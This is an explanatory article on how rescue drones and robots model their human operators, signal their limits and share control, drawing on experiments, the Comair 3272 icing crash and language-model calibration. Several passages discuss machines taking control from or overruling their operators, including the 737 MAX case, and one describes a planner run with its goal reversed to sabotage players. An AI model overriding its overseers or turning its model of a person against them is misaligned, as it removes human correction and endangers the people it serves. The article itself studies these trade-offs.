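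The researchers first had 14 people play ten games each, and sorted their play as chefs into three styles. Each new player then practised the waiter's role with a human chef, with software that imitated human chefs, with software that followed fixed rules, or not at all. Afterwards, they played with a human chef they had never met, whose style was similar to or different from the one they had practised with.

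The type of training made no significant difference to the results. Even practice with a human chef had no significant advantage over no practice, so the experiment cannot show whether simulated partners are as good as real ones. The game may have been too easy to pick up, or the study too small.

People also rated the two software chefs equally, and both below human ones, although one software chef performed significantly better than the other. Chang and colleagues suggest that people judge a partner by its behaviour as well as its results. A simulated firefighter might therefore need to act like a real one, with delays and unclear messages, before an operator takes the practice seriously.

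### Learning the job or learning the partner

The evidence that robots improve through joint practice is stronger than the evidence that people do. In the role-swap and fire experiments, a robot with a suitable algorithm worked better with people after a few rounds. In the Delft experiments, people understood the robot better, but the team's results did not improve. None of these studies shows that people and robots who have learned about each other outperform those who have only learned the job.

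The tasks were also small. The role-swap model had 27 states, and the fire exercise used a single screen with five houses. Participants in the fire experiment were told roughly how windy and dry it was before they began, so they never had to discover that something was wrong. A warehouse search lasts longer, and smoke may affect the drone before anyone has reported it.

More recent research appears to have moved on to new designs without repeating these experiments. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) reviews the field, including studies in which only one side adapts and studies in which both do. In one of the two-way studies, from 2022, a robot reused earlier strategies to adapt to new human partners, much as AdaPT does for new conditions, but the study had only 16 participants.

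Some researchers plan to measure accuracy and similarity separately. One proposal in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) is to give a person and a robot different facts about a task and let each share what the other lacks. The researchers would then count the corrections needed to make the person's knowledge complete, and the corrections needed to make it match the robot's. If both end up with the same eight of ten facts, their knowledge matches but each still lacks two.

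An experimenter could also swap partners after training. Suppose that untrained operators find 60% of casualties in a simulated search. After ten practice searches, they find 80% with the drone they trained with and 76% with a drone of the same model that trained with someone else. Of the 20 percentage points they gained, 16 would come from knowing the job and that type of drone, and four from the operator and drone adapting to each other. A fire service with those results could let any trained operator fly any trained drone and find only slightly fewer casualties. If operators found only 65% with the unfamiliar drone, the service would have good reason to keep each pair together.

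## How can a machine learn the limits of its human partner?

The robots in the role-swap experiments learned the order in which people liked to work. A search drone also has to learn what its operator can manage, because a warning or a takeover helps only if she needs it and accepts it. The software cannot observe this directly, so it has to infer four things from evidence that often has more than one explanation.

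| What the drone has to estimate | Evidence it could use | Another explanation for the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in each condition | Her mistakes in smoke and in clear air | A run of unusually hard rooms |
| Workload | Late replies, faster speech, a raised heart rate | Heat, or a bad radio link |
| Attention | Where she looks and how often she switches screens | She is checking a map of the same corridor |
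| Willingness to accept help | How often she lets the drone's corrections stand | She did not notice them |

Much of the research is about workload. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) describes an experiment in which people supervised a simulated drone while handling four tasks, including tracking and radio communication. The researchers varied how often tasks came up, so that people had too little to do, a normal load or too much, and predicted their workload using data from wearable sensors. The algorithms learned from workload figures that modelling software had produced for each situation, so they learned how busy a typical person should be, but an experienced operator may find the same situation easy.

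A single workload score is also little help in choosing what a machine should change. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) therefore keeps the signs of workload separate. If a camera shows an assembly worker hesitating as the robot passes her a part, the robot can slow the handover. If her eyes keep moving between the parts and the instructions, simpler instructions may help more.

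### Unable, or just doing it differently?

An operator who never flies the drone by hand in narrow corridors may lack the skill, or she may prefer to let the software do it. The drone should never hand her the controls there if she lacks the skill, but it could still do so in an emergency if she only prefers not to fly.

Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tried to distinguish what players couldn't do from what they chose not to do in Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare dishes together. They described each player by ten yes-or-no capabilities, such as handling tomatoes or chopping. Their software tried many combinations of capabilities, worked out a good joint plan for each, and kept the combinations whose plan resembled what the player had done.

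The simulated partners followed such plans, and the software got about a fifth of their capabilities wrong after five tasks. Then 15 people played 15 games each with some of their capabilities switched off. The software got between 46% and 75% of their capabilities wrong, depending on which ones were missing. Random guessing would have got half wrong. People had many reasonable ways to make a dish, so the software rarely found a plan close enough to theirs to learn anything.

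Comparing each game with a range of plausible plans reduced the error to between 27% and 39%, which still leaves many mistakes about what a person can do. Even a perfect list of capabilities would not predict which of several workable plans someone will choose.

### Deciding when to step in

Willingness to accept help is easier to track, because people respond to each offer. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) bases a method on this willingness and tests it in a game inspired by urban search and rescue. Players steered a robot across a frozen lake, an eight-by-eight grid partly covered by fog, while avoiding holes and slippery squares. In clear air, players saw correctly 90% of the time whether a neighbouring square was slippery, compared with 40% in fog. The robot was right 75% of the time in both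 conditions.

Those figures show why the robot has to estimate skill separately for each condition. If the player and the robot make errors independently, the player is right in 75% of their disagreements about a square in clear air, but only 18% in fog. A robot that always insisted or always gave way would therefore usually settle these disagreements wrongly in one of the two conditions.

Natarajan and colleagues had the robot estimate only whether the player would comply. On each turn, the method works as follows:

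1. The player chooses a move.
2. The software simulates what could follow if the robot carries out the move, blocks it, or makes a different move, with or without an explanation.
3. In each simulation, it draws on its current belief about the player to decide whether the simulated player complies. A simulated player who refuses usually makes a sensible move of their own.
4. The robot takes the action with the best simulated results.
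5. The software updates its belief when it sees what the real player does next.

A belief here is a probability distribution built from beta distributions, which are convenient for yes-or-no evidence. Beta(a, b) has an average of a/(a + b). Each acceptance adds 1 to a, and each refusal adds 1 to b.

A simplified version with one such distribution could run on the search drone. Say that the operator is steering through a smoky corridor and gets through safely 60% of the time without help. If the drone takes over and she accepts, they succeed 90% of the time. If she resists, the two work against each other and success falls to 50%. With q as the probability that she accepts, taking over is worthwhile when

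0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) > 0.6,

which means when q is above 25%. The drone starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every acceptance rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

| Evidence so far | Belief | Estimated chance that she accepts | Expected success if the drone takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 70% |
| 1 acceptance, 4 refusals | Beta(2, 5) | 29% | 61% |
| 1 acceptance, 5 refusals | Beta(2, 6) | 25% | 60% |
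| 1 acceptance, 6 refusals | Beta(2, 7) | 22% | 59% |

After four refusals, taking over is still slightly better than leaving her in control. After six, the drone should stop taking over. The threshold also depends on how well she does alone. In clear air, where she might succeed 80% of the time without help, the drone should take over only if she is more than 75% likely to accept.

A drone that stops offering help gets no new evidence about whether she would accept it. After only seven answers, there is still a 37% chance under Beta(2, 7) that her true acceptance rate is above 25%. She may also have refused because she was busy, and might welcome help an hour later. The drone could find out by occasionally offering help when little is at stake.

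### What happened with real players

Natarajan and colleagues first recruited 30 people and analysed results from 29. The robot used one fixed rule for when to intervene but varied what it did. Teams scored highest when it took control and lowest when it never intervened. But most players' least favourite robot was the one that took control without explanation, and they preferred one that blocked the move and explained why. The explanations did not significantly improve scores.

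The second study had 28 new participants, and the researchers analysed data from 25 of them. The adaptive robot significantly outscored the fixed rule (p < 0.001). Seventeen of the 25 players liked the adaptive robot best, five preferred the fixed rule and three did not answer. Players also trusted the adaptive robot more.

This is good evidence for the method as a whole but weaker evidence that modelling the person helps. The adaptive robot also planned further ahead than the fixed rule did, which could explain part of its advantage. The researchers tested a version that planned ahead without a model of the player, and it did worse, but only with simulated players. The real players all came from one university, and each played only two rounds with each robot, so the study can't show whether the estimates would stay accurate over months of work.

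### Passing a case to the person

A drone can also hand decisions over. In learning to defer, a program learns whether to answer each case or pass it to an expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the idea to Madras and colleagues, and later researchers have extended it to several experts. The program learns to minimise a combined penalty for making mistakes and consulting experts. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), consulting an expert adds to the penalty even when the expert answers correctly.

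Suppose the drone is as accurate as in the earlier figures, and the team loses 100 points for each mistake and 10 for each question to the operator. In smoke, the drone is right 55% of the time and the operator is right 75% of the time. The drone should ask her, because the team loses 45 points on average if it answers by itself and 35 if it asks (25 for her mistakes plus 10 for the question). In clear air, the drone should answer by itself, because the team then loses 5 points on average, compared with 35 if it asks. But if a busy radio channel cut the operator's accuracy in smoke to 60%, the team would lose 50 points on average when the drone asked, so it should answer by itself there too.

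A rule such as "ask whenever unsure" would miss that last case because it depends only on the drone's competence, which is itself hard to estimate. To account for the operator's competence too, the software needs her answers to many cases where the correct answer is known. Collecting those answers takes up her time before the software has saved her any. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses this problem by limiting how often the software consults experts while it learns. The standard method also assumes a fixed group of experts, whereas a fire service changes operators with every shift.

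### When the person adapts too

People change how they work in response to a machine, and the machine can take this into account. In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016), people and a simulated robot had to turn a table to carry it out of a room. The robot was better placed facing the door, where its sensor could detect the exit, but the table's starting position made turning the other way look quicker. If the two tried to turn the table in different directions, it did not move.

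The bounded-memory model assumes that people respond only to the last few steps. A person who disagrees with the robot switches to its strategy with some probability, which the researchers call adaptability. The software considered five possible values for adaptability: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If all five start out equally likely and the person refuses to switch once, the probabilities of these values become 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, respectively (ignoring the model's small allowance for random actions). The average estimate of adaptability drops from 50% to 25%, and a second refusal lowers it to 17%. The robot gives way to people who seem unlikely to switch and keeps turning towards the better position with the others.

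The researchers compared this robot with one that had learned people's preferences by swapping roles. Thirteen of 23 people ended up using the better direction with the adaptive robot, compared with six of 23 with the other robot (p = 0.036). People also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than a third robot that never gave way, which one participant called "stubborn" (p = 0.048). *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports that mutual adaptation also improved performance in navigation around people and in shared control, with similar levels of trust.

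In a pilot study of 30 people, the software sometimes misjudged people because it assumed that they considered only the previous step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot switched direction at the same moment, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other. The person then went back to their original direction, which the robot had just adopted, so the software recorded them as having adapted when they were insisting on their own direction. A memory of three steps described people's behaviour better, but a much longer one would have made the robot slow to detect a real change.

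In this experiment, the designers had programmed the robot with the better direction, so it was always right. A drone may not have that information, and if it steers its operator towards its own plan, it may lead her away from a better one.

### Why practice with copies is not enough

An agent may need millions of practice games, far more than people can play with it, so developers often train it with copies of itself. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that agents trained this way played Overcooked very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a program that imitated human play. Agents that had trained with such a program did better with it. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly.

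Two copies of an agent that train together can settle on any habit that works for both. One drone might learn to search the left-hand room when its partner hovers for a second. A person flying the partner drone does not know this habit and hovers for other reasons. The copies also rate the same plan as best. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained only with partners who made onion soup, the most efficient choice in that kitchen. When its human partner started a tomato soup, the agent spoiled it.

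Varied partners help, but an agent can learn to cope with many partners without learning how they respond to it. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained agents in stages. Its version of Overcooked had three recipes, each needing one ingredient from each player, and the players could not talk.

1. The researchers wrote simple partners that acted without considering the other player.
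2. They trained a second set of agents with several of these partners. The agents did not know which partner they had, so they learned to wait, see which recipe it started and join in.
3. They froze these agents and trained the final agent with them. Because its partners tended to wait, it learned to go first.

Training with frozen partners avoids the hovering problem because those partners cannot develop a private signal with the agent. Agents that had learned simultaneously succeeded in 100% of games with the partner they had trained with and in 18.75% with unfamiliar ones. For agents trained in stages, the success rate fell by between 5 and 28 percentage points. All six agent designs tested in simulation did better with unfamiliar adaptive partners after staged training.

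The final agent could also test its partner's abilities. When partners could make only some of the recipes, it picked up one ingredient and waited. A partner that could use it fetched the matching ingredient after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for one that could not. The agent changed its plan in 61% of the mismatched games, but only 21% of those changes led to a finished dish. A drone could offer its operator a short stretch of manual flying and observe how she handles it, as long as a poor result would do no harm.

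Twenty-five people then played ten games each with NestRL and with PACE, an earlier agent designed to adapt to its partner. Teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Results improved over successive games with NestRL but stayed roughly flat with PACE. People rated NestRL as more adaptive, although some of its success may have come from starting decisively and letting the person follow. Each game lasted 40 seconds and included no equipment failures.

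Other researchers are varying the setting as well as the partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports better results than earlier methods, including PACE, in Overcooked tests that included 73 people.

Mutual adaptation remains a small part of the research. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on AI that adapts to people or supports such adaptation. Both the AI and the people adapted in seven works, only the AI in eight, only the people in 12, and neither in 23. Ten works modelled uncertainty about the person, and 11 followed people beyond a single session. The review aimed to cover the range of methods rather than every publication, so these counts do not measure the whole field, but they suggest that little is known about long-term adaptation.

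### When the machine is wrong about the person

A wrong estimate can make itself harder to correct. If the drone's software underestimates an operator's flying skill, it will hand her the controls less often. She then has fewer chances to show that the estimate is wrong, and with less practice she may get worse until it is right. This is more likely when the software keeps a separate estimate for each condition, because each estimate is based on fewer cases. Occasional supervised test flights would give the software new evidence and the operator some practice.

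More sensors do not settle every question. Moghaddam and Alipour give the example of a factory worker who no longer looks up when a robot approaches. She may have learned correctly that it will stop, or she may have become complacent, and the difference shows only when the robot does something unusual.

The sensor data a drone uses to decide when to hold back a question could also show a manager which operators are slow, tired or reluctant to follow advice. Operators who suspect this have a reason to accept help they don't want, which would make the estimate of their willingness unreliable. The factory example limits the problem by making wearable sensors optional and using no cameras. It avoids cameras because visitors who have not agreed to be filmed also pass through.

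A fire service could go further and let the drone use only reply times and control inputs, then delete its estimates after each mission. But the drone would then start every mission with no information about its operator. In the corridor example, it would go back to a 50% estimate and might annoy the same reluctant operator with several more takeovers. She could avoid that by keeping the record herself and choosing whether to load it.

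### Should a machine be able to overrule its operator?

Jiang and Odom (2018), in *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams*, proposed a rescue robot that could take over a search, for example when its operator spent too long in one area. They cited findings that human error caused half of the failures that disabled disaster robots, and that operators rarely change a robot's level of autonomy even when doing so would help. They also described an old dispute between designers who hold that the person must always have final authority and others who argue that the machine needs it when there is no time for a person to decide.

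In the frozen-lake experiment, players scored best when the machine took control, but they disliked it, and people who dislike a system may stop using it. The greater danger is that software can overrule a competent crew because of one faulty sensor, as in the 737 MAX crashes. A model of the person does not protect against this, because it contains no information about whether the machine is right.

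Learning a model of a person's limits does not ensure that the machine will use the model to help. Natarajan and colleagues also ran their adaptive method with its goal reversed, so that it tried to lower the team's score, and it kept players from reaching the other side of the lake.

One compromise is to let the machine step in first and let the person overrule it by repeating a command. The fixed-rule robot in the frozen-lake studies gave up control if the player kept choosing the same move. The drone's operator could likewise cancel a takeover by repeating her command. This works in a corridor where the drone can hover while she decides, but not when a ceiling is falling and there is time for only one command.

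## How can a system show that it is nearing its limits?

A machine can correct for a growing problem without showing how hard it is working, which leaves the person who will have to take over unaware of the problem. This is called silent compensation. Suppose the search drone is hovering in a corridor while a draught slowly strengthens. Holding still takes 10% of its steering power at first, and that figure rises by 10 percentage points each minute. For nine minutes, the operator sees a steady picture. Then the drone has no power left to add, and it drifts towards the wall when the draught is at its strongest. An operator who could see the power figure would have had several minutes' notice.

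### An autopilot in ice

On 9 January 1997, Comair flight 3272, a twin-propeller Embraer EMB-120, was approaching Detroit on autopilot with 29 people aboard. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), a thin, rough layer of ice had formed on the wings during the descent, and the pilots may not have been able to see it.

Air traffic control told the crew to slow to 150 knots and turn left. The autopilot began the turn, but the iced-up aircraft kept rolling. When the bank reached about 23 degrees, the autopilot started turning the control wheel to the right to limit it, and turned it further as the bank steepened. The captain noticed the falling speed and said, "Looks like your low speed indicator." About three seconds later, as the bank steepened beyond 45 degrees, the autopilot disconnected. The wheel swung from 18 degrees right to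 19 degrees left, and in less than two seconds the aircraft was almost upside down. It then crashed, killing everyone aboard.

The autopilot had apparently worked as designed. The pilots could have seen the wheel turning right while the aircraft banked left, but the signs were slight until about eight seconds before the upset. By then the crew were dealing with the aircraft's speed. The NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force on the wheel. Simulator tests indicated that they could have kept control up to the autopilot's disconnection by reducing the angle at which the wings met the air.

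Comair's manuals already banned using the autopilot in icing from unusually large water droplets, because the autopilot could mask changes in how the aircraft handled. But pilots cannot distinguish a 40-micron droplet from a 100-micron one, so they could not reliably tell when the ban applied.

After the Comair accident, the crew of another EMB-120, Westair flight 7233, felt their aircraft shudder in icing conditions and turned off the autopilot themselves. It rolled from side to side and dropped 600 feet below its assigned altitude, but they regained control. This supports the case for an early handover, although the Westair crew had also used their de-icing equipment, which the Comair crew probably had not.

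Seeing ice does not always allow a crew to prevent a loss of control. FlightGlobal reported that another Comair EMB-120 crew saw ice building up, turned the anti-icing systems to their highest settings and added power. The aircraft still slowed from 200 to 140 knots with the autopilot engaged, and it rolled through 360 degrees before the crew landed safely.

The NTSB mainly blamed the Comair accident on the FAA's inadequate icing standards and its failure to ensure that airlines adopted suitable speeds and de-icing procedures. It also criticised the crew for accepting such a low speed without extending the flaps. It did not treat the autopilot as the main cause, but an FAA engineer's draft report had identified the masking problem a year earlier.

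### Where a warning can come from

The simplest warning goes off when a measurement crosses a limit of the design envelope. For example, the drone could raise an alarm when its battery falls below 20% or a sensor detects thick smoke. These checks are fast and easy to explain, but they cover only what the machine measures, and the right limit may change with conditions.

The EMB-120's stall warning had this second weakness. With clean wings, it shook the control column when the wings met the air at 10 degrees, well before they stalled at 18. But wind-tunnel tests showed that a wing section with a thin layer of rough ice and a small ridge could stall at only 5 or 6 degrees. The Comair aircraft was therefore already out of control when the warning came. On the ATR 42 and 72, another airliner family, the warning limit dropped from 12.5 to 7.5 degrees when pilots turned on the anti-icing system.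 The lower limit helps only if pilots realise they need the system.

A machine can also look for unfamiliar inputs by comparing what it observes with what it expected. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, used a measure called the surprise index. This is the total probability that the robot's model assigns to all outcomes less likely than the one observed. It runs from 0 (very surprising) to 1 (entirely expected).

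Suppose the drone's model predicts that after ten seconds the drone will be 10 metres down a corridor, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the drone is actually at 9 metres, the index is 0.32, because the model gives a 32% chance of being at least 1 metre off in either direction. At 8 metres, the index is 0.05. If the alarm is set to trigger a closer check when the index falls below 0.25, only the second result would trigger one.

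Conlon and colleagues calculated the index separately for each coordinate of a simulated robot's position and used the lowest value. Over 20 runs in each condition, this value averaged 0.88 when the robot's model included a rough patch of ground, 0.16 when the patch was unexpected, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the route.

The method detects surprises only in the quantities that designers choose to monitor. A drone could fly through smoke exactly on schedule while its camera misses every casualty, and monitoring its position would not reveal the problem. The method can miss silent compensation for the same reason. The drone in the draught stays exactly where its model predicts, so its software would also have to monitor steering power to detect the compensation.

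After a surprise, the robot can estimate its probability of success, since the surprise alone does not show whether the task is likely to fail. When the surprise index fell below a threshold, Conlon and colleagues' robot simulated the rest of its journey ten times, using what it had just learned about its surroundings. From these simulations, it calculated a confidence score between 0 and 1 for reaching its goal within 60 seconds of driving. The score reflected how many simulated journeys met the time limit and by how much they met or missed it.

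In one test, the score started high, fell when the robot met the rough patch about 20 seconds into the drive, and dropped almost to zero when the robot found a wall at about 40 seconds. The score was higher before then because the robot's model did not contain the wall, and running more simulations with that model would not have corrected the score.

The simulations were also slow. Checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds on average, while a full assessment took 46 seconds. A higher threshold triggered more assessments, which made the score more accurate but took more computing time. The researchers excluded computing time from the 60-second limit. A ground robot can often stop and wait for an assessment, but the Comair crew had only seconds.

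Finally, a machine can learn its blind spots from people's corrections. In 2018, Ramya Ramakrishnan, who had led the fire-fighting experiment with AdaPT, worked with other colleagues on a way to do this for agents trained in simulation. The agents lacked some information that mattered in the real task, so a safe situation and a dangerous one could look identical to them.

For example, a drone without a smoke sensor might record the same grey image in harmless haze and in thick smoke. If its operator corrects it on six of 20 flights with such images, its software can estimate a 30% risk for any grey image, even though it can't distinguish the dangerous flights from the safe ones. It can request help if that risk is too high. A single flight, with or without a correction, is not enough to show how risky grey images are.

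This method depends on people noticing the mistakes. If the operator never learns that the drone missed someone under a blanket, she makes no correction, and the software may count the flight as a success. She may also correct the drone only because she prefers another route. A situation unlike any in the records remains a blind spot for the software unless unfamiliarity alone prompts it to request help.

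### Do people act on these signs?

A warning is useful only if it changes what the operator does. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses "assurance" for any property or behaviour of a machine that affects a person's trust in it, even if it lowers that trust. A drone's report that it has a poor chance of finding casualties in smoke is a useful assurance if the operator responds by sending a firefighter.

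In a 2013 driving experiment, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested a continuous version of this, a display of seven bars that showed how uncertain the automated car was. *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, reports that drivers with the display spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks than drivers without it, but took over faster when necessary. The display apparently helped them decide when they could safely look away.

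Kunze and colleagues ran a simulator experiment with 34 people. An automated car drove for 20 minutes at 70 miles per hour through changing fog while the participants searched for shapes on a tablet. Half of them also had a display of a beating heart, whose rate rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as visibility fell. At the end, in the thickest fog, the car signaled the driver to take over seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

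| Measure | With the display | Without the display |
|---|---|---|
| Closest approach to a collision, in seconds (higher is safer) | 2.77 | 1.64 |
| Strongest sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 1.64 | 2.45 |
| Time to first steering or pedal input, in seconds | 2.09 | 2.36 |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the third was not. People with the display handled the takeover better, probably because they already knew more about the traffic, but they did not react measurably faster. As the fog thickened, they looked at the road more and trusted the car less. The other group's attention and trust did not change measurably with the fog.

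But the display had drawbacks. People who had it completed fewer searches, even in clear conditions, and said the drive took more effort. They spent about 12% of their time before the takeover looking at the display instead of the road. The experiment also favored the display because the only failure came when the heart rate was at its highest. Nobody faced a failure at a low rate, or hours of high rates when nothing went wrong.

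In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters and could switch between manual and automatic control at any time. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The researchers gave some participants reports based on 100 simulated journeys and deliberately gave others random reports, some of which were wrong.

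People failed less often with the simulation-based reports than with no report (p < 0.0001). This may be partly because they abandoned more missions, which did not count as failures. Abandoning a mission can be sensible, and the payment scheme favored it when a crash was likely, because participants lost 3 points for abandoning a mission and 5 for failing one. The analysis also treated each task as an independent result even though every participant did several, which probably made the evidence look stronger than it was.

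Participants drove more themselves after low-confidence reports and used automatic control more after high-confidence ones, and they tended to do so whether or not the reports were accurate. The random reports could therefore mislead them, for example into leaving a poorly performing robot in control. Accurate reports barely changed ratings of the robot's reliability and capability, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed most of the effect.

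The reports also came only at the start. Conlon and colleagues noted that such reports can quickly go out of date, so their later robot reassessed itself during the task. A drone that reports good confidence at the warehouse door should not keep displaying that message after smoke fills the corridor.

### When a language model states its confidence

A language model can state its confidence in words, such as "I'm fairly sure", or as a percentage. Its stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that, for example, nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Researchers can compare stated confidence with the model's internal confidence, such as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer in a multiple-choice test. The two may differ because the model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer.

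In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared how accurate models were with how accurate people thought they were. People overestimated the models when they read their usual explanations, and longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the models' internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. The models tested are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

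Another 2025 paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that common tests teach models to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns nothing, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. An answer that is 60% likely to be right then loses 0.6 points on average (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), while one that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2. The model scores best by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, provided it can estimate that likelihood.

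This scoring rewards honest uncertainty on the test questions, but the estimates may still be poor on unfamiliar ones. If a language model writes the drone's messages, "I'm confident the room is empty" is useful only if the confidence is based on how accurate the separate image software has been in similar conditions.

### Why drills can teach the wrong response to an alarm

Because drills make rare dangers look common, they can mislead people about even a well-tested alarm. Suppose the drone has a detector that sounds an alarm in 90% of dangerous minutes and in 5% of safe ones. On real missions 2% of minutes are dangerous, while in drills the instructor makes 30% of them dangerous. If p is the share of dangerous minutes, the chance that an alarm is right is

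0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)).

| In 1,000 minutes | Real missions | Drills |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous minutes | 20 | 300 |
| Correct alarms | 18 | 270 |
| False alarms | 49 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 27% | 89% |
| Dangerous minutes without an alarm | 2 | 30 |

The detector is equally good in both settings. But an operator who has trained only in drills will expect nearly nine in ten alarms to be real, when on missions just over one in four are. She may conclude that the detector is broken and start ignoring it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

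Whether she should take over at every alarm depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose she loses 100 points for staying out of a real emergency and 50 for an unnecessary takeover, because it leaves other rooms unsearched. In drills, taking over at every alarm loses about 6 points per alarm on average, compared with 89 for ignoring it. On missions, taking over loses about 37 and ignoring it loses 27, so the response she learned in drills is worse there than doing nothing.

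If the penalty for an unnecessary takeover were only 10 points, taking over would be right in both settings. On missions, taking over is right whenever the penalty for a missed emergency is at least 2.7 times the penalty for an unnecessary takeover (49 false alarms divided by 18 correct ones). Often the best response is to check the raw video quickly before deciding, but she has little reason to practise that in drills where nearly every alarm is real.

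### Better alarms and earlier handovers

An instructor could make danger as rare in drills as it is in real missions, but trainees would then need 500 minutes of practice, instead of 33, to experience ten dangerous minutes. It would be more practical to teach the takeover itself with frequent emergencies, then add some long sessions with a realistic number of false alarms. The instructor should also give the trainee the expected figures as counts, such as "18 of 67 alarms are real", so that a run of false alarms does not surprise her.

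Engineers can also make the detector stricter. If it caught 80% of dangerous minutes and sounded in only 1% of safe ones, about 62% of its alarms on missions would be right. But it would miss four of the 20 dangerous minutes in every 1,000 mission minutes, instead of two. Alternatively, a second detector could check each of the original detector's alarms. If the two were equally accurate and their errors were independent, 87% of the confirmed alarms would be right, and the pair would catch about 16 of the 20 dangerous minutes. Two programs that use the same smoky camera image would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second detector should use different evidence, such as heat or sound.

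A graded display can show a problem growing, instead of only staying silent or sounding an alarm. Kunze and colleagues suggested displays that people can notice out of the corner of their eye, because their participants disliked having to keep checking the heartbeat. For the drone in the draught, a bar could show how much steering power remains. If the draught kept growing at the same rate, a warning at 50% would come after four minutes, five minutes before the drone lost its position.

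The NTSB wanted a similar warning in aircraft when the bank or pitch first exceeded the maximum the autopilot would normally command. On Comair 3272, this warning would have come about eight seconds, perhaps slightly more, before the autopilot disconnected, and the NTSB thought it might have let the pilots avoid the upset. The NTSB also recommended that pilots of turboprop airliners fly by hand whenever they turn on the anti-icing systems. Hand flying lets pilots feel the changes directly, but it adds work during an approach, when they are already busy.

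A system can also hand over control sooner. For another aircraft, the Mitsubishi MU-2, the FAA required a device that disconnects the autopilot before it can raise the nose far enough to cause a stall. AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) asked why the FAA considered this important for the MU-2 but not for other aircraft, including the EMB-120. Disconnecting early leaves the pilot with an aircraft that can still be flown, but a surprised pilot may need time to understand why the autopilot disconnected.

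Some machines have a safer option than an immediate handover. The drone could back out of the corridor while it still has power to spare, then prompt the operator for instructions. If she is on the radio and misses the prompt, the drone is already out of the draught. An airliner cannot stop in the air, so its crew needs the warning early enough to act on it.

NASA researchers Chancey, Politowicz and Le Vie have proposed adapting the warning to the person. Their paper, *Enabling Advanced Air Mobility Operations through Appropriate Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes a system that would infer from an operator's actions, and perhaps her eye movements, that she has a mistaken mental model. It could then change its display or choose training to correct it. For example, if the drone's operator kept accepting reports of "nobody here" in smoke, the software could show the camera's poor record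 in smoke next to each report and schedule a smoke exercise. The proposal has no experimental results yet. The software could also wrongly infer that an experienced operator is mistaken when she accepts the report because a firefighter has already searched the room.

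## Can training prepare a team for failures nobody foresaw?

An instructor can rehearse only the failures somebody has thought of, but failures can be unforeseen in different ways. The drone operator may meet a known failure in an unexpected situation, such as when plaster dust in a building with no fire causes the wobble she has practised only in smoke. She may meet a new combination of known failures, such as thick smoke just as the video link drops, so that she can't check the drone's reports against the picture. Or the drone may fail in a way nobody had imagined.

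Failures that nobody had imagined are probably rarer than they seem after an accident. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, quote the FAA's definition of unexpected events as "ones which surprise the pilot by violating expectations". By that definition, an event can be unexpected even if engineers knew it was possible. The Lion Air crew, for example, had never heard of MCAS, which Boeing had designed. In such cases, ordinary calibration training can pass on what someone already knows.

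### A known failure at an unexpected moment

In a 2013 study, NASA psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when emergencies appeared just as they do in training. However, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in ways they had not seen before. Geven attributed this to drills, which don't give pilots practice in recognizing an emergency because they already know which one is coming.

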